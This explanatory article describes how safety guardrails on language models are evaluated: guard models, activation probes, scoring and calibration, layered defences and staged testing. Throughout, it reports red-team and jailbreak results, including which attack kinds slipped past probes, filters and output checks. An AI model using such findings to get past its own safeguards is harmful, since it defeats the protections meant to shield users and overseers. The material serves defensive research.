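# How safety guardrails on language models are evaluated

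## What is a safety guardrail, and what can be measured about it?

A safety guardrail is any mechanism meant to stop a language model from giving harmful help, either by refusing a request or by blocking the answer. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text, and some of what they learn would help a person build a weapon, break into a computer network or defraud someone. Companies that offer these models to the public therefore add guardrails. No guardrail is perfect, so the companies and outside researchers also try to measure how well guardrails work.

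A guardrail can fail by allowing harmful content or by blocking legitimate requests, such as a nurse's ordinary question about overdoses. Reducing one error usually increases the other. Some users also deliberately try to get past the guardrail, and its performance on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well it will stop them.

### Kinds of guardrail

One kind of guardrail is trained into the model. Developers train it to decline harmful requests, which requires no extra machinery once the model is in use. With GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the focus of this training from whether the user's intent looks acceptable to whether the answer is safe. Under this approach, called safe-completions, the model should help as far as the safety policy allows. This makes measurement harder because a model may answer a dangerous question without giving dangerous help. Counting refusals is therefore no longer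 enough, and somebody has to judge whether each answer is safe.

Other guardrails are filters. An input filter checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that attackers could get a model to word a harmful answer so that it looked harmless when the output filter checked it without the prompt. The paper replaces the two filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and answer together. This takes about 50% more computation than the two filters did.

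Most current filters are themselves language models. Developers train these guard models, such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, to label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Running a second language model over every conversation adds expense and delay, and the main attraction of a probe is that it reduces both. A probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes anyway as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a simple probe on a model of 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small guard model of 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) attributes the saving to reusing internal features instead of putting the text through another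 language model. However, a probe works only with the model it was trained on, so each new model needs a new probe and new measurements.

Developers often chain guardrails together. In Anthropic's production design, a probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a guard model, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system flags the exchange. During a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, while the full system flagged 0.05%. Treating the probe's 5.5% as the refusal rate would therefore overstate refusals by a factor of about a hundred. A flag from the probe alone uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so Anthropic can set a low threshold for the probe.

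### One request, several guardrails

Suppose a user of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, asks for help with a respiratory-virus experiment that keeps failing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards that request must pass before the user gets an answer.

A fast topical classifier checks only whether the conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the two areas where OpenAI runs this extra monitoring. The virus question does, so the conversation gets a closer review that a question about sourdough would not. The main model may refuse on its own, which ends the process. If it starts to answer, activation classifiers (OpenAI's name for probes) monitor its internal state as it writes. When the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content,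 then stops or resumes the answer. OpenAI reserves this pausing for higher-risk uses. A safety reasoner, a guard model that works through OpenAI's list of threats, can also block the response. An account that keeps reaching risk thresholds may get an automated review, sometimes a human one, and in the worst cases a ban.

OpenAI lists help with troubleshooting a respiratory-virus experiment as an example of what its monitoring restricts, but vetted life-science organisations can apply for access that permits some work of this sort. Whether a block is correct can therefore depend on who is asking, and a test set that labels prompts "harmful" or "harmless" without identifying the user doesn't account for this.

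### From two words to a score

A language model's basic output is a probability for every token that could come next. Guard models in the style of Llama Guard put their verdict in the first token, "safe" or "unsafe". One could simply take the likelier word. The probabilities behind it carry more information, though, and Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out the usual way of extracting it: discard every token except the two labels and rescale those two so that they add up to one. If z(unsafe) and z(safe) are the raw values the model gives the two tokens, then

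score = exp(z(unsafe)) / [exp(z(unsafe)) + exp(z(safe))]

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.54 and "safe" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over all other tokens. The score is the probability of "unsafe" divided by the sum of the two, or 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60. The guardrail compares this score with a threshold to decide whether to block the text. It blocks the text at a threshold of 0.5 and lets it pass at 0.7.

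Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, a study of guard models for Taiwanese users, skip the rescaling and use the first token's probability directly, which gives 0.54 for the same text. With a threshold of 0.55, the text is blocked with rescaling but not without it, though the guard model is the same. The instructions given to the model affect the score more. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked seven general-purpose models that accept both images and text to classify the same inputs under 15 wordings of one instruction. The standard deviation of an input's score across wordings averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and the test set. Purpose-built guard models may vary less, but a threshold still makes sense only for a particular model with particular instructions.

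Labels that a guardrail scores at 0.9 may be right more or less often than nine times in ten. The common measure of this discrepancy is expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

A guardrail's decision can have more than two outcomes. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which covers guardrails for Bangla, refuses a prompt when its unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it for review when the classifier's uncertainty reaches 0.45, and allows the rest. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", and the operator decides how to handle it. When Chu and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, Qwen3Guard's rate of wrong blocks roughly tripled. A published figure for such a model therefore means little unless readers know how the middle label was counted.

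### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Once a threshold is set, each text has one of four possible outcomes. Suppose an invented test has 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones.

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 90 (correct block) | 10 (miss) | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 20 (wrong block) | 980 (correct pass) | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the guardrail blocks, here 20 / 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful texts that it blocks, here 90 / 100, or 90%. The two rates together are the operating point. A higher threshold would give a different operating point, perhaps with 5 wrong blocks and 70 correct ones. Choosing between them requires deciding how bad a miss is compared with a wrong block.

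Plain accuracy can be misleading when most prompts are safe. This guardrail is right on 1,070 of 1,100 prompts, about 97%, but one that blocked nothing would still score 91%. Chu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 665 Taiwanese prompts, 133 of them unsafe. Its accuracy was 89%, even though it missed 58 of the unsafe prompts (44%) and wrongly blocked 14 safe ones.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The invented test contains 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such pairs. Each of the 90 blocked harmful prompts must score above each of the 980 passed harmless ones, so 88,200 pairs are in the right order. Each of the 10 missed harmful prompts must score below each of the 20 wrongly blocked harmless ones,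 so 200 pairs are in the wrong order. The table doesn't show the order of the other 11,600 pairs, so AUROC could be anything from 0.882 to 0.998.

Conversely, a good AUROC doesn't guarantee good results at the threshold an operator can use in practice. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe built at Reflection AI with three language models acting as guard models. On isolated cybersecurity requests, the probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962 against 0.953 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But all three language models did better than the probe when the comparison covered only false-positive rates below 10%, the part of the range that a public service would use. The AUROC differences are small enough to be noise, but an operator who looked only at AUROC would not have seen the reversal.

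Attack success rate applies when the harmful inputs come from somebody trying to get past the guardrail. It is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result despite the guardrail. Someone must decide what counts as obtaining it, and this judge may be a person, a written rule or another model. The unit of counting matters too. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Reflection AI's model, Beam, and estimated that the probe would cut the success rate from 8.27% of attempts to 0.56%. Counted by harmful behaviour instead, 16 of 88 still had at least one successful attack that the probe did not flag, down from 77. An attacker who needs to succeed only once should care about the 16. (The attacks were also made without any feedback from the probe, so the result does not cover an attacker who adjusts to it.)

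### Guard model, guarded model, deployed system

Published results often don't clearly distinguish between three things that can be tested. The first is the guard model or other monitor alone, judged by whether it labels texts correctly. The second is the guarded model alone, protected only by its trained refusals. The third is the deployed system with all its safeguards switched on, which is what users and attackers encounter.

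OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports figures for the model alone, the monitor, and the deployed system. On severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol without the monitor avoided an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time. On a separate set of difficult examples, the monitor, which combines a topical classifier and a safety reasoner, caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases. These two percentages are not comparable, because they measure different things on different examples. To test the deployed system, OpenAI used the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on a collection of cybersecurity tasks. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The model completed 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the guardrails on, and none after further fixes. The final result applies only to that attack, and the UK AI Security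 Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing.

The error rates of the guard model and the guarded model only set limits on the error rate of the whole system. In the earlier example, the guard model misses 10 of the 100 harmful prompts. Suppose the guarded model alone would give harmful answers to 20. The system gives a harmful answer only when both models fail on the same prompt. That should happen about twice if the failures are unrelated, ten times if the guarded model fails on every prompt the guard model misses, and never if the failures don't overlap. Wrong refusals add up because either model can cause one. If the guard model blocks 20 of the 1,000 harmless prompts and the guarded model refuses 15, users lose between 20 and 35 legitimate answers.

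So the overlap between two safeguards' failures matters as much as either one's error rate. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two will fail on different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues checked for overlap on recorded jailbreak attempts. They found that the scores of a probe and a guard model agreed less than those of two guard models, and that the probe and guard model together let the fewest attacks through. But attackers look for inputs on which every safeguard fails, so multiplying the separate miss rates underestimates how many attacks will get through, and there is no real substitute for testing the whole system. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey, reports a "pass guardrail rate" for the guardrail and a separate attack success rate for the system.

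### Four stages of evaluation

A measurement also depends on when the tester takes it. A detection rate measured on the same texts used to set the threshold will overstate the guardrail's performance, and an operator can learn little about attackers from a rate measured on ordinary traffic. Evaluation is therefore divided into four stages, which the Guarded-V2X study follows.

Anthropic developed its exchange classifier after attacks on the previous generation exposed the gap between input and output filters. Cunningham and colleagues set the new classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It refused 0.038% of production traffic. In a separate test, paid attackers made 226,000 queries trying to get past it and found two serious weaknesses.

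"Validation" has two meanings here. Machine-learning papers usually call the data on which researchers choose settings a "validation set", and Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds on a "validation split" in this sense. In the four-stage scheme, that is calibration data, and validation means measuring a guardrail that no longer changes on data that was not used to build it.

| Stage | Question | Data | What may still change | What it reports |
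|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses | Where does the system fail, and in what ways? | Exploratory prompts, known attacks, awkward harmless requests | Anything: policy, training data, models, the choice of guardrails | Kinds of failure, with examples |
| Calibration | What does a score mean, and at what score should the guardrail block? | Labelled texts kept out of training | The conversion of scores into probabilities, and the threshold | Calibration error, the chosen threshold and its expected operating point |
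| Validation | Does the fixed guardrail perform as expected on ordinary use? | Fresh, ordinary texts that played no part in training or calibration | Nothing | False-positive rate and detection rate, with their uncertainty |
| Stress test | What can a determined attacker still obtain? | Inputs made to defeat the guardrail, including attacks that adapt to it | Only the attacks | Attack success rate, and the effort a success took |

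## Where does the system fail before anything is tuned?

Before looking for weaknesses in a guardrail, testers must decide what it has to prevent and which attackers it has to withstand. If they send a model a hundred harmful prompts without deciding this first, the number it answers means little.

### Requirements and attackers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sets out five steps for developers in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*.

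1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep dangerous users away from it, and maintenance safeguards keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, from attack exercises, fixed test sets or automated attacks. Outsiders should collect or review some of it.
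4. Plan regular reassessments, because new attacks will appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements.

Testing begins only at step 3, because a developer who sees the results first can settle on a requirement that the system already meets. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a post introducing the paper, turns the usage policy "Users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" into a requirement that the safeguards prevent this use. Unlike the policy, which holds even for a system with no guardrails, the requirement is one that a test can show a system fails.

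A threat model describes the attackers and their abilities. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) assumes an attacker with ordinary access to a commercial chatbot, who sends one prompt and doesn't revise it after a refusal. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026), the Guarded-V2X study, considers models that handle messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. Its attacker may be an insider with valid credentials and may spread an attack over two turns. The study leaves out radio jamming and forged signatures, which other defences are supposed to handle. A guardrail that does well against the first paper's attacker could still do badly against an insider.

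The developer then lists the routes by which harm could pass, such as the user's prompt, an uploaded image, a retrieved document or the model's answer, and the guardrail that covers each. Dewangan and Msahli do this for five families of threat, with a main guardrail and a backup for each. A gap in the list reveals a weakness without any testing.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, report results for two guard models that read only text. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as text, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. Neither blocked any of the same requests sent as images, or any harmless images, because the images never reached them.

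### The unguarded baseline

Evaluators first test the model with its external guardrails switched off. Its trained refusals normally remain, because only the developer is likely to have a version without them.

Unless the model is also tested without the guardrail, the guardrail can get credit for refusals the model would have made anyway. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, WildGuard blocked none of the harmful image requests, yet only 4% succeeded, compared with 6% without any guard model. On Pixtral-12B, a model that answers such requests more readily, 60% of attacks succeeded without a guard model, and about the same share succeeded with either text-only guard model. A guard model that could read images cut the rate to 2%.

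Even when WildGuard could read the attacks, it produced only 41–45% of the combined refusals, and the model it guarded produced the rest. Testers can recover this split from stored results without further testing, since a blocked prompt never reaches the model and the two kinds of refusal can't overlap. But the difference from the baseline is a better measure of what the guardrail added than its share of refusals, because a guard model might block only prompts that the model would have refused anyway.

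The baseline also depends on what the judge counts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, sent 720 harmful prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and recorded answers to 73.2% of them. A keyword check decided what was a refusal, and everything else counted as an answer. One of the authors then read 40 of the answers and found harmful content in 34. If that sample is representative, the model gave harmful help on about 62% of the prompts. (In the Guarded-V2X study, the unguarded models accepted every direct attack.)

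### Adding layers one at a time

The tester now switches on one guardrail, repeats the same prompts, switches on the next, and so on. NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning*, a page in the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, gives an example. NVIDIA took a sample chatbot built on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old OpenAI model, and scanned it with Garak, an open-source tool that sends known attacks and counts how many fail. It started with the bare model and added written instructions on how to behave, then "dialogue rails" that refuse unwanted topics, then "moderation rails" in which a language model checks the input and output. These are four of the twelve attack classes, with the share of attacks that failed:

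| Attack class | Bare model | + instructions | + dialogue rails | + moderation rails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for malicious code | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Known malware signatures | 4.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Completing offensive text | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |

Adding guardrails did not always increase protection. The instructions made the model worse at resisting prompts to complete offensive text, and protection against role-play jailbreaks fell when the moderation rails were added. NVIDIA later repeated the scan with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the instructions alone lowered protection in 12 of 16 attack classes, in one class from 100% to 10%. The full set of guardrails brought that class back to 100%, so testing only the finished system would not have revealed the drop. The instructions may be weakening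 protection that the other layers then have to restore.

NVIDIA did not test whether the guardrails also blocked legitimate requests, which is a serious gap: a chatbot that refused everything would score 100% in every row. Cognetti and Krishnamachari did measure this cost. They put Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes/no question, in front of Qwen as an input filter. The share of harmful prompts answered fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. (The harmless prompts deliberately contained alarming words, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.)

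They also tested a gentler arrangement, in which Jev blocked only the prompts with the highest scores and checked the model's answers to those with middling scores. Comparing the results with and without this check shows that it stopped seven answers to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones, so nearly half of its blocks were wrong.

The credit each layer gets depends on the order of the layers. In *LLM Vulnerability Scanning*, the instructions gained 42 percentage points on malicious code and the dialogue rails gained 1.5, but the dialogue rails might have gained most of the 42 if they had come first. The same caution applies to *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), where an input guard raised the defence success rate from 32.4% to 45.1% and the later guards together raised it to 53.7%. The input guard screened every attack first, including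 those a later guard would have caught.

One alternative is to start with the full system and remove one layer at a time. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that evaluations of 16 of the 19 layered defences in its sample measured layers by removing or isolating them. But "removing" is ambiguous for a layer that decides cases that other layers pass to it, since those cases must still be allowed or blocked. The paper examined a system that screens AI agents' use of outside tools, and found that switching off one such layer changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what "switching off" meant. Evaluators should therefore report what happened to the cases the missing layer would have decided.

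Testing each layer alone and combining the results can't replace testing the full stack either. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used this method to predict that a stack of seven layers would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

### Breaking failures down

A guardrail can stop every attack of one kind and none of another, which an overall failure rate doesn't show. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven layers was a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It stopped all 100 prompts from an attack class that leaves strange-looking text and none of the 100 from a class that uses fluent sentences, for an average of 50%. A probe in the same stack caught 89% of plain harmful requests and none of the fluent attacks, while the guard model caught 96–98% of every class.

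How easily a model fails also depends on the type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. The speaker attributed the gap to companies' investment in defending against a narrow set of dangerous requests. This explains how a model can look robust in its developer's report and still produce embarrassing output on the day of release. It also means that an average score across harms depends mostly on which harms the test set includes.

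### The Four-Checkpoint study

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tried to locate failures by defensive layer in commercial models whose guardrails they couldn't see. Their framework has four checkpoints. Two concern the prompt, one looking for harmful words and one judging the user's intent, and two do the same for the answer. The researchers took 81 harmful requests and reworded them in 13 ways, each aimed at one checkpoint. With the unaltered requests included, this gave 1,104 test cases for each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 3,312 in all. (Newer models have since replaced all three.)

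A language model then graded every answer on a four-level scale. The usual yes/no count treats only full compliance as a success, which gives 22.6%. The study's weighted rate also gives partial credit for partial leaks, and it comes to 52.7%:

| Grade | Share of answers | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | 28.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Partial leak: a refusal that reveals some specifics | 7.0% | 1/3 | 2.3 |
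| Majority leak: most of the requested information | 41.7% | 2/3 | 27.8 |
| Full compliance | 22.6% | 1 | 22.6 |
| Total | 100% | | 52.7 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from majority leaks. Refusals that still leak some information add only 2.3 points, although they are the obvious reason to want a weighted measure.

There is a good case for counting majority leaks somehow, because an answer that gives most of a harmful procedure isn't a refusal, and a yes/no count that treats it as one is misleading. Counting them also changes where the system appears to fail. On requests that disguised the user's intent, GPT-5 complied fully 7% of the time, which makes its judgment of intent look strong, but the weighted rate was 62%.

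The particular weights are harder to defend. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju spaced them evenly because the grades run from 0 to 3, and they offer no evidence that a majority leak does two thirds of the harm of a full answer. Instructions with a crucial step missing may be useless, or the reader may find the missing step with a search engine. The total would be about 36% if partial and majority leaks had weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and 64% if a majority leak counted as a success and a partial leak as a failure.

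The grading is a bigger problem. The judge had to decide whether an answer contained "most requested information", but it saw only the answer and the general category of harm, not the request. Some of the rewordings changed the question enough that a detailed answer might have been legitimate. The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models under test. It agreed with human grades on 91 of 100 answers, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether the grades reflect real harm. The shares in the table are more useful than either headline number, because readers can apply their own weights.

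Where the models fail is also uncertain. Averaged over the three models, the weighted rate was 13% for attacks on the check for harmful words in prompts, 60% for attacks on the judgment of intent, and 72% and 79% for attacks on the two output checks. But the attacks on the output checks also disguised the user's intent, which by itself had a rate of 60%. And since the researchers saw only prompts and answers, they couldn't tell whether an output check had failed or had never existed. The study gives good reason to suspect that the models handle disguised intent badly, but much weaker evidence that output checks are the weakest layer.

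### Deciding what to fix first

With a list of failures in hand, a developer has to choose where to start. Dewangan and Msahli score the risk that remains from each threat as

R = p × I × (1 − D)

where p is the likelihood of the threat, I is its impact, and D is coverage, the guardrail's detection rate against that family of threats. All three run from 0 to 1. The formula is a standard one in security, and *Assessing Risks and Modeling Threats in the Internet of Things* (2021) uses the same form for connected devices.

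Suppose one threat is common, mild and well covered (p = 0.5, I = 0.4, D = 0.9). Its score is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. A rare, severe and poorly covered threat (p = 0.05, I = 1, D = 0.2) scores 0.05 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.04. The rare threat ranks higher, even though the common one is ten times as likely. Raising the rare threat's coverage from 0.2 to 0.6 would lower the total score by 0.02, as much as eliminating the common threat.

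However, the ranking reverses if the rare threat's likelihood is 0.02 instead of 0.05, which lowers its score to 0.016. Few developers could tell those two likelihoods apart. Dewangan and Msahli suggest estimating p from the frequency of attacks in simulation logs, but that frequency reflects how the researchers set up the simulation. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes updating the likelihood with records of incidents and test attacks. That should help with common threats, but much less with rare, severe ones, which leave few records. Attackers also choose their targets, so p may rise wherever D is low.

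Rating impact depends on values as much as facts. Someone has to compare a leaked address with a working weapon, which is awkward on a scale that stops at 1. Rating the mild harm at 0.4 implies that the worst possible harm is only two and a half times as bad. Lowering that rating to 0.01 would give the common threat a score of 0.0005, so it would hardly seem to deserve attention.

A tester can measure coverage, but the result holds only for the attacks in the test. The filter that blocks improbable text would have D = 1 if the tester knew only about the strange-looking attacks. One automated attack method got past Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model just 3% of the time, but a different method succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

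A low failure rate at this stage shows only that the attacks the tester already had didn't work. An attacker may try others, so the result can't support a claim of robustness. Developers will use these results to add guardrails, retrain models and set thresholds, and they can measure the improvement against this baseline. But they will also fix the particular failures that these prompts exposed, so good results on the same prompts afterward are weak evidence that the guardrail works on others.

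## What does it mean to calibrate a guardrail?

"Calibrating" a guardrail can mean either of two things. Probability calibration adjusts the scores a guardrail gives to texts so that they can be read as probabilities, meaning that about 90% of the texts with a score of 0.9 are harmful. Threshold setting means choosing the score at which the guardrail starts blocking. Papers call both "calibration", which causes confusion because a guardrail can do well on one and badly on the other.

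Suppose a developer squares every score. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.25, but the texts stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. If the developer also moves the threshold from 0.9 to 0.81, the guardrail blocks the same texts as before. But if the scores were accurate probabilities before, squaring makes them inaccurate.

A guard model can rank texts well but still miss most harmful ones at its usual threshold and give poor probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen guard models, including ShieldGemma 2B, a small model from Google. One test used SafeRLHF, a collection of chatbot answers, about half of them harmful. ShieldGemma 2B scored 90.9% on area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking on which random scores would get about 50%. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, its F1 score was 26.2%. F1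 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of blocks that are correct. If nearly all its blocks were correct, the model caught only about 15% of the harmful answers. Its scores were also poor probabilities, with an expected calibration error of 35%. This may be partly because ShieldGemma checks a text against one policy at a time. Lowering the threshold would catch many of the missed answers without retraining, but it wouldn't make the scores better probabilities.

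### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

Expected calibration error (ECE) starts from the guardrail's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the label it chose. A score of 0.03 therefore counts as 0.97 confidence in "safe". The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence (Liu and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width) and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of labels that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

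ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. An invented test with 100 predictions in two bins works out as follows:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.97 | 80% | 17 points | 0.80 × 17 = 13.6 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 60% | 5 points | 0.20 × 5 = 1.0 |
| 100 | | | | 14.6% |

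A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated guardrail has all its points on the diagonal. Here the larger bin falls below the diagonal, which means overconfidence, and the smaller bin lies slightly above it, which means slight underconfidence. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so an evaluator who reports only the ECE leaves out whether the guardrail is overconfident or underconfident.

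The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the average squared difference between the guardrail's probability of "unsafe" and the true label, counting unsafe as 1 and safe as 0. At a probability of 0.97, the squared difference is 0.0009 if the text is unsafe and 0.94 if it is safe. In the example, the Brier score is 0.200, and three quarters of it comes from the 16 mistakes at 0.97 confidence.

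Correcting the two confidence levels to 0.80 and 0.60 reduces the ECE to zero, but the Brier score only to 0.176, because the guardrail still gets 24 labels wrong. The Brier score thus reflects both calibration and the guardrail's ability to tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

Like plain accuracy, ECE and the Brier score can both look very good for a guardrail that blocks nothing. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful and every prompt gets a score of 0.01, the ECE is zero and the Brier score is 0.0099, far better than in the example above. Evaluators should therefore report a detection rate alongside either measure, and they shouldn't compare Brier scores from test sets with very different shares of harmful text.

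### How good the probabilities are

Liu and colleagues conducted the first systematic study of the question, testing nine guard models on twelve public datasets of prompts and answers. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, at 11.4%. Liu and colleagues consider any ECE above 10% poor. Six of the nine models tended to be overconfident. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their labels with more than 90% confidence.

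Attacks made the probabilities worse. On prompts produced by various automated attacks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8%, the best of the models tested, but an ECE of 34.9%. If both figures describe the same labels, most of the ECE came from underconfidence, meaning that WildGuard was right more often than its scores implied. An F1 score of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the labels were wrong, whatever the mix of prompts, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong labels. Underconfidence must therefore account for at least 21 points. Many of the attacks WildGuard caught probably scored only a little above 0.5, so an operator who raised the threshold to avoid blocking ordinary users would let those attacks through.

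A guard model's calibration also depends on which model's answers it is checking. On answers to attack prompts, Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% when the answers came from Qwen and 39.4% when they came from Zephyr, another open model. These groups contained only 62 and 33 answers, so some of the difference is noise. Small samples also push ECE up, because random gaps in different bins add together instead of cancelling. Still, an operator can't assume that a calibration result for one guarded model applies to another.

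A guard model may give bad probabilities because it is judging the prompt instead of the answer. Liu and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to judge answers that consisted of a single space. A blank answer can't be harmful, but the model's average probability of "safe" was 63% when the prompt was harmless and 16% when it was harmful, so it was largely judging the prompt. Lek and colleagues found the same fault in newer models by attaching 250 safe answers first to harmless prompts and then to harmful ones. The share that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points, and WildGuard's rose by 31. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and answers, hardly changed.

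### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling is the usual remedy for overconfidence. The developer takes labelled texts that the guard model didn't train on and divides the raw values for "unsafe" and "safe" by one number, the temperature T, before converting them into a score:

score = exp(z(unsafe)/T) / [exp(z(unsafe)/T) + exp(z(safe)/T)]

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1. The developer tries different values and keeps the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows quickly when the model gives the correct label a tiny probability. The developer then uses that same temperature for all new texts.

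In the invented test, the best temperature is about 2.5. It lowers the 0.97 confidence to 0.80, which matches the accuracy of that bin, and reduces the ECE from 14.6% to 1.7%. But a single temperature can't correct errors in both directions. This one also lowers the 0.55 confidence to 0.52, although those labels were right 60% of the time and their confidence should have gone up.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't improve AUROC. It also doesn't change any decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but it can at other thresholds. For example, a text that scored 0.97 before scaling can fall below a threshold of 0.9 afterwards, so the operator has to set the threshold again.

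Contextual calibration needs no labelled texts. The developer gives the guard model an input without content, such as "N/A" or a single space, and records the probability of each label. Any preference for one label counts as bias. For each real text, the developer divides each of the two labels' probabilities by the one recorded for that label, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Llama Guard 3, for example, gives a blank prompt a 0.905 probability of being safe and a 0.095 probability of being unsafe. If it gives a real prompt a 0.30 probability of being unsafe, the method divides 0.30 by 0.095 to get 3.16, and 0.70 by 0.905 to get 0.77. The corrected probability is 3.16 / (3.16 + 0.77) = 0.80, which changes the prompt's label from "safe" to "unsafe". This is equivalent to lowering the threshold on the original score from 0.5 to 0.095, so the method does some threshold setting, although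 it is called probability calibration.

A blank prompt is harmless, so a guard model that calls it safe is correct, and it's odd for contextual calibration to treat that answer as bias. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration makes it label as unsafe almost anything it gives more than a 0.5% probability of being unsafe.

Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guard models, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Even the improvements should be read with care, because two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, and on those a model looks better just by labeling more prompts unsafe. On ToxicChat, whose mostly harmless prompts come from real users and are closer to what an operator would see in ordinary use, the method raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 14.5% to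 21.7%. When the models classified answers instead of prompts, the method helped only two of nine.

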